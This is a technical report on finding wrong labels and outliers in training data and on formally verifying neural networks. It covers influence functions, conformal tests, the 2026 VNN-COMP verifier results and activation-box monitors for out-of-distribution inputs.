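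A field test from October 2026 gives much lower figures. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed the labels of 400,000 scanned documents from litigation against tobacco companies. In the test set of 40,000 pages, 11.8 percent of the labels were wrong or doubtful. They then ran confident learning at its default settings with eleven models. It estimated an error rate of only 2 to 6 percent. It found 10.5 to 22.8 percent of the bad labels, and 40 to 57 percent of its flags were correct. Flagging every page whose predicted class differed from its label found more of the bad labels, 23.5 to 38.4 percent, with similar precision. The most accurate model found the fewest errors.

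This is probably because the models had learned the same mistakes. Across the whole collection, 3,253 pages labelled "letter" were memos. A model trained on thousands of such pages will classify the next memo as a letter too, so its prediction will agree with the wrong label. This large-scale masking persists even when records are held out, because the remaining records contain the same error.

Confident learning still does well on the more familiar image sets. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.967 to 0.998 on versions of CIFAR-10. AUC is the chance that a random wrong label is scored as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a version of CIFAR-100 with 41.3 percent wrong labels, the method estimated 34.7 percent. Good results on these sets are a poor guide to how the method will perform on a company's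 own records.

### Estimating the effect of removing a record

A record may have a large or small effect on the finished component, whether or not it looks unusual. In the five-point example, refitting the line without the last point lowers the prediction at x = 5 from 16 to 10.

An influence function estimates such a change without retraining. It measures how fast the result moves as the record's weight in training drops slightly below 1, and extends that rate in a straight line to a weight of zero. The estimated change in the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on a test example z′ when z is removed is

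(1/n) · g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

Here n is the number of training examples, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss.

The same approximation estimates the change in the line's prediction at the deleted point as leverage times ordinary error. This gives 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, but the true change is 6. For the middle point, the estimate is 0.4 and the true change is 0.5. The approximation is worst for points with high leverage, which are often the ones that matter most. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) also notes that influence functions often underestimate changes in models with many parameters.

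*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought the technique to modern machine learning. Its derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). On handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining for the 500 most influential examples. The check on a small neural network was easier to pass because retraining started from the finished weights instead of from scratch.

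#### Why the estimates fail for deep networks

Deep networks usually break these assumptions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that training rarely runs to convergence and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, so H may have no inverse. The usual fixes make the formula computable but change what it estimates. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that the estimates fit a different quantity much better: the effect of removing an example while keeping the network close to its current state. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports that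 a record's influence fades as training continues, even without randomness in training.

Randomness in training makes it hard even to check the estimates. Two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights can differ by more than the effect of one record. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found almost no correlation between predicted and actual effects at first, but the correlation approached 90 percent when the researchers averaged over hundreds of training runs. These checks require a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 runs to test the removal of 50 examples from the training data of a small language model. For each of 50 random seeds, the model was trained once on all the data and 50 times with a different example missing.

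In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid the randomness by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, then calculate the influence exactly by working backwards through the training steps. When they removed a random 1 percent of CIFAR-10, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true results, against 0.25 for earlier methods. The method requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weight of each record. Many standard training procedures do not, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) confirms that the method's validity depends on the training recipe. The result describes a single run, so engineers who plan to retrain with a new random seed need an average over several runs.

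Datamodels make the same prediction in a different way. Engineers train many networks on random subsets of the data and record one output of each, such as the score for a particular test image. They then fit a linear model whose inputs are 1 for each record in the subset and 0 for each record left out. If the coefficient for record 17 is −30 hours, including that record lowers the predicted life by about 30 hours. On CIFAR-10, *Datamodels* (2022) found an almost perfect match between the linear predictions and the average output of 100 networks trained on each new subset. But the fit needs many training runs, and predicting the effect of deleting one record from the full dataset requires extrapolation when the subsets contain half the data, as in one of the paper's experiments.

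#### Using influence to find wrong labels

Influence methods can find wrong labels by looking for training records that harm predictions on trusted examples. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed 20 percent of the labels in a set of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept 5,000 clean images as the trusted set. One method, TracIn, ranks records by adding up their effects at several stages of training. When the researchers measured harm by the loss, 54 percent of the records in the top tenth of the ranking had wrong labels. When they measured it by the network's raw score for the correct class, 83 percent did. Removing the top tenth of the score-based ranking and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the loss-based ranking.

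For a true influence function, however, the raw score gave a worse ranking than the loss, so no single measure suits every method. Results also depend on the data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) found over 90 percent of the mislabelled handwritten digits with under 1 percent false alarms, but the separation was much weaker on chest X-rays.

High influence does not always point to the kind of record that engineers would expect, either. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that taught a particular grammatical pattern or fact. The records with the highest influence were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. An influence score is therefore a reason to inspect a record, and it is no guarantee about the trained model. (Proofs about faulty training data require different methods.)

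### Outlier tests with a limited false-alarm rate

All of these methods produce a ranking, and somebody has to decide where to stop reading it. A conformal test sets the cut-off by comparing a new record with n reference records that the engineers believe to be normal. With a score s that is higher for stranger records, the p-value of the new record is

p = (1 + number of reference records with sᵢ ≥ s_new) / (n + 1).

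If two of 99 reference records score at least as high as the new one, then p = 3/100 = 0.03. If the engineers flag every record with p ≤ 0.05, the chance of flagging a normal record is at most 5 percent.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 records is equally likely. A normal new record is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, whatever the score measures. *ConfHit* (2026), whose formula treats low scores as unusual, adds that the engineers must build the score without using the reference records or the new one. Exchangeability fails if the new records come from another test rig or a hotter season. It also fails if the reference set is 1,000 time windows from ten bearings and the new window comes from an eleventh. Comparing one score per bearing would be safer, but with ten bearings the p-value cannot fall below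 1/11.

The 5 percent false-alarm rate is an average over possible reference sets. With 99 reference records, about one set in twenty gives an actual rate above 9 percent, and the engineers cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) presents a stricter version whose guarantee holds for the particular reference set in use.

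Testing 50,000 normal records at a 5 percent threshold would produce about 2,500 false alarms. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values can be used to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged records. A standard procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the false discovery rate the engineers will tolerate. It then flags the records with the k smallest p-values. To flag 100 of 50,000 records with q = 10 percent, their p-values must be at most 0.0002, which is possible only with at least 4,999 reference records.

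The test limits false alarms but not missed outliers. If the scores were random numbers, the false alarm rate would still be at most 5 percent, but the test would miss about 95 percent of the outliers. Faulty records in the reference set can make it miss more. If five of the 99 reference records are faulty and have the highest scores, any new record that scores below them gets a p-value of at least 0.06 and is not flagged.

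Even a check with a low false-alarm rate can wrongly flag every rare valid case. At a rate of 1 percent, the ten false alarms among the 1,000 bearings could be the ten heavily loaded ones.

### Comparing outlier detectors

The number of outliers a test misses depends on the score it uses, and researchers can measure that number only on data whose outliers they already know. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detectors on 2,446 datasets, which included real faults and frauds, classes treated as outliers, and synthetic data. For detectors with adjustable settings, the results are averages over several settings. The table shows six of the detectors. The best possible rank is 1 and the worst is 14.

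| Detector | Source of the score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | A pretrained network that needs no fitting to the new data | 4.84 |
| EGMM | A combination of several Gaussian mixture models | 4.88 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse a record's surroundings are compared with its neighbours' | 6.20 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the kth nearest record | 6.68 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate the record from the rest | 9.56 |
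| NPT-AD | A deep network trained on each dataset | 11.44 |

Simple methods thus did better than many deep networks trained for the task, which were sensitive to their settings. Pretrained networks did best overall and were also fast. But ranks varied widely between datasets, and even the best method overall often ranked far from first on individual datasets.

Older results probably overstate how well simple distance measures detect outliers. ADBench, the usual benchmark since 2022, has only 57 datasets, and Ding and colleagues argue that its outliers mostly resemble random noise that makes a record stand out in many columns at once. Scores also vary widely between its datasets. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) lists AUCs between 0.47 and 0.55, close to guessing, for all detectors on the aloi dataset, but above 0.95 for most of them on a breast cancer dataset.

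For the new benchmark's collection of real faults and frauds, Ding and colleagues kept only datasets in which a random forest trained on labelled outliers could separate them from normal records with an AUC of at least 0.6. This excludes faults that leave little trace in the columns. The detectors were also trained on normal records alone, whereas engineers cleaning a training set must fit their surrogate to data that still contain faults. The benchmark therefore does not measure how well the detectors handle masking. Detectors that learned from labelled outliers did significantly better than those that did not, so the expert's verdicts on the first flagged records are worth keeping as training data for the next search.

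## How does abstraction prove that a trained network meets a requirement?

Engineers also check the network itself, because a network trained on clean data can still misbehave. A proof tool represents a whole region of inputs at once, passes that representation through the layers, and checks whether the resulting range of outputs meets the requirement.

Two neurons are enough to show the main methods. Most networks in this field use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take

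y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1, with the requirement y ≤ 1.5. This network computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds. The task is to prove it from the weights alone.

Interval arithmetic gives each neuron the range [0, 1] and therefore puts y in [0, 2]. This range is too wide to prove the requirement because interval arithmetic again does not account for both neurons sharing the same x.

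Splitting the input range at zero solves the problem. For x in [−1, 0], the first neuron always outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y ≤ 1. For x in [0, 1], the second neuron always outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so again y ≤ 1. The split helps because each neuron's input then has a known sign, which determines whether ReLU returns that input or zero. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) identifies ReLU layers as the main source of lost precision, because the analysis must allow for both outcomes at every unstable neuron, meaning one whose input sign it cannot determine.

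### Zonotopes and linear bounds

A tool can also use a zonotope to track how the neurons depend on each other. A zonotope describes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) describes how to pass one through a network. Multiplying by weights and adding are exact. At an unstable neuron, the tool finds the range of the input, fits a straight line to the ReLU function over that range, calculates the line's largest errors, and adds a new unknown to cover them.

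In the example, x is itself the first unknown, β₁. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) always lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2, which gives

- ReLU(x) = β₁/2 + 1/4 + β₂/4
- ReLU(−x) = −β₁/2 + 1/4 + β₃/4

When the tool adds the two, β₁ cancels and leaves y = 1/2 + β₂/4 + β₃/4, which lies in [0, 1].

Linear bound propagation, the basis of the CROWN family of tools, bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines. If the input z of an unstable neuron ranges from l to u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the curve. The lower line can be az for any slope a from 0 to 1. Here the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1, so the method proves that y ≤ 1 without any splitting.

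In a deeper network, the tool works backwards. It writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, then replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. It can then easily find the maximum of the resulting linear formula by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the formula larger.

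The slopes of the lower lines affect how tight the bound is. With a slope of 1/2 for both neurons, the example gives y ≥ 0. Slopes of 1 and 0 give y ≥ x, which only shows that y ≥ −1. Both bounds are true, so a poor choice of slopes makes a proof harder to find but doesn't make it invalid. α-CROWN, a later version of the method, adjusts the slopes automatically to make the bound as tight as it can.

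*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of verification methods, compares how much computation the methods need for a network with d layers of w neurons each. The table lists the methods roughly from the loosest bounds to the tightest.

| Method | What the tool keeps track of | Growth in computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | A separate range for each neuron | dw² |
| Zonotopes | Unknowns shared between neurons | dw³ |
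| Linear bounds | An upper and a lower line for each neuron | dw³ |
| Linear programming | All the lines together, in one optimisation problem | Polynomial in d and w |
| Exact methods | Both cases of every unstable neuron | Up to 2 to the power dw |

### Branch and bound

Linear bounds are sometimes too loose to prove a requirement that the network meets. The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) returns 0 for negative x, x for x between 0 and 0.5, and 0.5 for larger x. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 0.6 for x between −1 and 1. Intervals give y ≤ 1, and linear bounds with the best choice of slope give y ≤ 0.75.

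Branch and bound picks an unstable neuron and treats its two signs as separate cases:

- If x ≤ 0, both neurons output 0, so y = 0.
- If x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x and the second at least x − 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5.

Both cases meet the requirement, so the proof is finished. If either had remained unproven, the tool would have kept splitting it until it proved every case, found a counterexample or ran out of time.

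Tools can split inputs as well as neurons. According to Ladner and colleagues' account of the 2026 verification contest, the French tool PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. α,β-CROWN uses the signs assumed in each case when it computes its linear bounds, and runs the calculations on a graphics processor.

Splitting on neurons makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because the network becomes linear once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed. But n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. For the 300 neurons of one ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Good bounds make the method practical by settling most cases before the tool has to split them further.

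### Exact solvers and the limits of speed

Engineers can also give the whole problem to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a general-purpose tool that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. For every ReLU with input z and output h, they add the condition "either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0". They also add the opposite of the requirement, such as y > 1.5. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the requirement holds.

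Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ uδ
- h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

These conditions force h = z when δ = 1 and h = 0 when δ = 0. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, they instead give the upper line from linear bound propagation and the two lower lines of slope 0 and 1. The exact and approximate methods therefore differ only in whether δ must be a whole number.

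Stable neurons need no δ, so tighter ranges for z leave the solver with fewer choices. *SART* (2026) describes a way to reduce the number of δ variables. On four small networks that recognise handwritten digits, an approximate version of its method proved stability for one to five more images out of 100 than an earlier tool, PRIMA, and took about a third less time. The largest of these networks had nine layers of 100 neurons.

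No known method is fast for every network. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a requirement is NP-complete. This means a proposed input is quick to check, but a fast general method for finding one would also lead to fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method.

One of the contest's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, turns logic puzzles into networks and shows why verification is hard. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let inputs a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise, so adding up one such neuron per clause counts the false clauses. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, the network can also add up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for each input, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.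 An input that makes both sums zero exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast and exact verifier could therefore quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution.

Approximation only partly avoids the problem. Suppose an exact method can prove that a network is stable for changes up to some size. Li, Xie and Li report that no fast method can guarantee to prove stability for even a fixed fraction of that size for every network, unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions. However, these results concern the worst case. Four tools in the 2026 contest solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, which had up to 100 variables.

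### Merging neurons into a smaller network

Computing time can grow quickly with network size, so it may help to prove the requirement on a smaller network. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, build a smaller network M whose output is never lower than that of the original network N. If M(x) ≤ c for every allowed input x, then N(x) ≤ c too, because N(x) ≤ M(x).

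Merging is safe only for neurons that affect the output in the same way, so the method first replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies and divides its outgoing connections among them. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its value always pushes the final output in the same direction. The network still computes the same function, but it can have four times as many neurons.

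Two neurons of the same kind in the same layer can then become one. Their outgoing weights are added together. Each incoming weight becomes the larger of the two originals if the neurons push the output up, and the smaller if they push it down. For example, let a and b lie between 0 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(2a − b) + ReLU(2a − 2b) + ReLU(a − 2b)

with the requirement y ≤ 5.5. All three neurons push the output up. The largest weight on a is 2, the largest on b is −1, and the outgoing weights add up to 3, so merging all three gives 3·ReLU(2a − b). The merged neuron's value is at least as large as each of the originals' because its weights are at least as large and its inputs are never negative. Its contribution is therefore at least the sum of theirs. The same argument applies to every further merge, so the guarantee holds however many neurons the tool combines.

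The condition that inputs are non-negative is necessary because raw inputs can be negative, unlike the outputs of earlier ReLU neurons. Merging ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) from the first example would give 2·ReLU(x), which equals 0 at x = −1, where the original network gives 1. Engineers can avoid this by shifting the inputs so that they start at zero and adjusting the network to match.

#### Refining the network after a false alarm

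A merged network may violate a requirement that the original meets. The tool handles this with a loop:

1. Merge neurons and try to prove the requirement on the smaller network.
2. If the proof succeeds, stop, because the requirement also holds for the original.
3. If the verifier returns a counterexample, run the original network on it.
4. If the original also violates the requirement, report the counterexample. Otherwise it is spurious, so split a merged neuron and try again.

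In the example, the merged network outputs 6 at a = 1 and b = 0, which exceeds 5.5. The original outputs only 5 there, so the counterexample is spurious. At this input, the three original neurons have the values 2, 2 and 1, while the merged neuron has the value 2. The third neuron differs most from the merged one, so the tool splits it off. The refined network, 2·ReLU(2a − b) + ReLU(a − 2b), never exceeds 5, which proves the requirement with two neurons instead of three.

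This loop is a form of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Microsoft has used to check Windows device drivers, as Urban and Miné note. Refinement sometimes goes on forever for ordinary programs, but it must end for a network because enough splits restore the original network. The verifier may still run out of time long before that.

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using the Marabou verifier with a limit of 20 hours per problem. On 90 problems about the networks' required behaviour, merging raised the number solved from 35 to 58. For problems solved both with and without merging, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The final networks had 385 neurons on average, more than the original 310, but were easier to verify.

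On 900 local stability problems, merging reduced the median time from about 15 seconds to 0.03 seconds, but the number solved also fell from 893 to 805. Newer tools do far better on these networks without merging. In the 2026 contest, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, although they used graphics processors.

#### Merging neurons with similar values

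Ladner and Althoff's method of merging neurons also works for activation functions other than ReLU. For a given input region, their tool looks for neurons whose outputs all stay close to the same value. It removes them and adds the range of their combined effect to the next layer. Suppose two neurons have outputs in [0.98, 1.00] and [0.97, 0.99], and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Their combined effect lies in 2·[0.98, 1.00] − [0.97, 0.99] = [0.97, 1.03], so the tool replaces both with that interval. The smaller network produces a range that contains the original network's output. This guarantee applies only to the chosen input region, so a new region usually needs a new reduced network.

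Merging neurons does not by itself guarantee that a proof about the smaller network holds for the original. *DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons that behave alike on a dataset, but neurons that agree on every example in it can still differ on other inputs. According to Ladner and Althoff, 80 to 90 percent of the neurons remain when this kind of clustering must have formal error bounds.

Even a sound method can give a wrong answer if the program implementing it has a bug. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes that verification tools output proofs that a separate program can check. One part of the proof shows that the smaller network meets the requirement, and the other shows that the smaller network covers everything the original can do. These proofs can be exponentially large, but proving the requirement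 on fewer neurons should shorten them. The paper sets out the design but does not yet test it.

### What the tools achieved in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP contest provides the best evidence of what verifiers can do. In 2026, 13 tools competed, up from the seven that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organisers ran the tools on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, which the competing teams chose by vote. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportionate share, so large benchmarks counted no more than small ones.

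| Tool | Score | Requirements proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
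| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94 percent of the main track and all 245 problems in a second track. Vibecheck came close behind without a single wrong answer, although its developers had created it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without any branching. It still solved 46 percent of the problems, so many of them do not need the more elaborate methods.

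A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 requirements for the largest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, but only 123 of 200 for two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and the benchmark's designers had removed the problems that simple methods could solve. α,β-CROWN left 209 problems unsolved, and 190 of them came from five sets of image classifiers, including these transformers.

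#### Wrong answers that the contest can and cannot detect

The heavy penalty for wrong answers sharply lowered some scores. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 problems but scored no points because it gave 86 wrong answers. Agate's team attributes its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples.

False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. The contest organisers can run the network on a counterexample, but they usually do not know whether a requirement holds. They therefore accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports that a requirement holds if none of them violates it. Under this rule, the organisers counted 204 such answers as correct, although SobolBox's developer acknowledges that the method is unsound.

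ACT reported that all 200 requirements for the vision transformers hold, while no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT's answers may all be right, but the contest results are not enough to confirm it. Another benchmark tests for unsoundness by including problems with counterexamples that are hard to find. On its 60 problems, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one.

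### Rounding errors

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps in a calculation can change its result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 1. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two programs that run the same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs, and one may violate a requirement that the other narrowly meets.

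Earlier contests allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that exceeded the limits slightly. But this changes the problem. If a requirement holds for x ≤ 1 and fails at x = 1.00001, one tool can correctly prove it while another submits 1.00001 as a counterexample, and the contest would have to accept both answers.

The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output clearly violates the requirement, the counterexample counts as correct and can show that another tool's proof is wrong. If the output violates the requirement only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample cannot be used to reject another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software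 that runs the network.

The same problem affects real products. Even if a proof for exact real numbers shows that y ≤ 1.5, rounding could push y above 1.5 when its exact value is close to that limit. Engineers could instead prove y ≤ 1.49 and show separately that rounding on the aircraft's hardware changes y by less than 0.01. Some tools account for rounding themselves. PyRAT's developers say that its results remain sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Urban and Miné conclude from current practice in avionics that this kind of soundness and automation are the two properties that safety-critical software most needs from a formal method.

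### Using counterexamples to collect better data

A real counterexample shows engineers where the network needs attention. Suppose the bearing estimator may change by at most 20 hours when the sensor readings change by 5 percent, but a tool finds a change of 60 hours at heavy load and −20 °C. The engineers should first check whether those readings can occur together. If they can, the training records near that point may suggest a cause:

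- If there are no records nearby, the training set has a gap, and the engineers can run bearings under those conditions on a test rig.
- If similar records have very different labels, the engineers can investigate them like any other contradictory labels.
- If new measurements show that bearing life really does change that quickly, the requirement is too strict there and the network may be right.

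The engineers need to measure the correct output at the counterexample, because copying the label of the nearest record would train the network on the assumption that the two inputs have the same correct output.

One counterexample does not show how many inputs violate a requirement. If the requirement for the absolute-value network were y ≤ 0.8, a tool might report only x = 1. Every input below −0.8 or above 0.8 would violate it, so new measurements near x = 1 alone would miss half of the violating inputs. NNV, one of the tools in the contest, can calculate the complete set of violating inputs when an exact analysis is feasible. Engineers could then spread their new measurements over the whole set.

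Retraining on the new data changes the weights throughout the network, so it can fix one violation and create another elsewhere. The old proofs no longer apply, so the engineers have to run them all again. Adding many records from one difficult region can also make the training set less representative of ordinary conditions.

### Requirements, regions and accuracy

A proof covers only the requirement and the inputs that somebody specified, and the range of those inputs may be much smaller than its description suggests. In the contest's MetaRoom benchmark, networks must recognise objects in a room when the camera moves slightly. The best tools solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the designers' example movements are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees, far less than a robot's camera will move.

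The region may also not exactly match the inputs the engineers care about. For the sentence classifiers, the designers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to convert the versions to lists of numbers, and drew a box around the results. A proof covers every point in that box, including points that correspond to no sentence. But another rewording with the same meaning may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model itself.

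Local stability does not imply accuracy either. A network that always predicts 3,000 hours is perfectly stable but useless. If a network misclassifies a photograph, a proof of stability around that photograph shows only that the network makes the same mistake on every slightly altered copy the proof covers. Training a network to be stable can also reduce its accuracy. One of the contest's networks for CIFAR-10 photographs, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the full range in each colour value, classified 83.5 percent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that its classifications were both correct and stable for 66.0 percent. For a network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

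## Can a network's internal activations show which data are outliers?

The activations inside a trained network can reveal some outliers. Examples of the same class tend to produce similar activations, so an example with very different ones is worth checking even if each of its raw values seems normal. Researchers call the search for such inputs out-of-distribution detection. Most detectors are used to monitor a network in service, but engineers can also use them during design to examine a training set.

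### Boxes around activations

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, use intervals to summarise the activations of each class:

1. Run the training set through the finished network and record the activations of a layer near the output.
2. Sort the records by class, leaving out examples that the network misclassifies.
3. Divide each class into clusters of similar activations.
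4. In each cluster, note the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These ranges form a box.
5. For a new example, look up the boxes of the class that the network predicts. If the activations fall outside all of them, flag the example.

Suppose a network sorts bearings into "healthy" and "worn", and the watched layer has two neurons. Three healthy bearings produce the activations (1, 2), (2, 3) and (1.5, 2.5), which give the box [1, 2] × [2, 3]. A new example at (1.8, 2.9) passes. An example at (4, 2.5) is flagged because 4 lies outside [1, 2], even though 2.5 lies within [2, 3].

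A box ignores relations between neurons. In all three training examples, the second value exceeds the first by 1. The point (2, 2) breaks this pattern but lies inside the box. Henzinger and colleagues also tried "octagons", which limit the sum and difference of every pair of neurons. An octagon would flag (2, 2), but also (1.8, 2.9), where the difference is 1.1. On handwritten digits, boxes on four layers detected more unknown digits than octagons on one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

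A network that estimates remaining life has no classes. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) suggest treating the whole training set of such a network as one group.

### How a wrong label can hide an outlier

Suppose somebody has labelled a worn bearing "healthy", and its activations are (6, 7). If the network has memorised the wrong label, its prediction matches the label, so step 2 keeps the example. The box grows to [1, 6] × [2, 7], 25 times its previous area, and (4, 2.5) now passes. If the network instead classifies the bearing as "worn", step 2 leaves it out and the box stays small. But networks often memorise their training data. The networks that Henzinger and colleagues tested matched 98 to 99 percent of the training labels.

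Clustering may limit the damage. If (6, 7) ends up in its own cluster, its box is a single point and (4, 2.5) is flagged again. Engineers should therefore look at any cluster with very few examples.

Large empty areas inside a box are another warning sign. Only two of the 25 unit squares in the enlarged box contain data. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) uses this kind of measure to judge how well the data cover each box, and adds a third verdict, "uncertainty", to acceptance and rejection.

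### On/off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) introduced an earlier method that records only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off. For each class, it stores the pattern of every training example that the network classifies correctly. A new example passes if its pattern differs from a stored one in at most γ positions, a limit the engineers choose.

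The two methods miss different outliers. In the bearing example, all the activations are positive, so every pattern is "on, on" and the pattern method accepts (4, 2.5). If the training activations were instead (3, 0) and (0, 3), the box [0, 3] × [0, 3] would accept (3, 3), but the pattern method with γ = 0 would flag it because the two neurons were never on together in training.

Recording several levels per neuron would help with the first weakness, but *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that it makes differences harder to interpret. If four rising levels are coded 00, 01, 10 and 11, the neighbouring levels 01 and 10 differ in two positions, while 01 and 11, which are two levels apart, differ in only one.

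Cheng and colleagues tested the method on ordinary images of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.19 percent of them, and the last column of the table follows from that rate and the other columns.

| Differences allowed (γ) | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Misclassified images that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
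| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

With a larger γ, a flagged image is more likely to be misclassified, but the method misses most of the errors. For stop signs, with γ = 3, the method flagged 4.58 percent of the images, and 54.5 percent of the flagged images were misclassified. Those percentages would fit a set of only 240 images, with 11 flagged and six of those misclassified, so they may be imprecise.

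### Searching a training set with held-out data

Checking training examples against boxes built from the same examples finds nothing, because the boxes span the lowest to the highest values of those examples. Henzinger and colleagues state this as a general property of their method. The check can therefore flag only the examples left out in step 2.

To search a training set for outliers, engineers can hold out a tenth of the data at a time, as with the simple models, and use the rest both to train the network and to build the boxes. If they rebuild only the boxes and keep a network trained on all the data, that network may have memorised the wrong labels, and the faulty examples' activations may then look normal.

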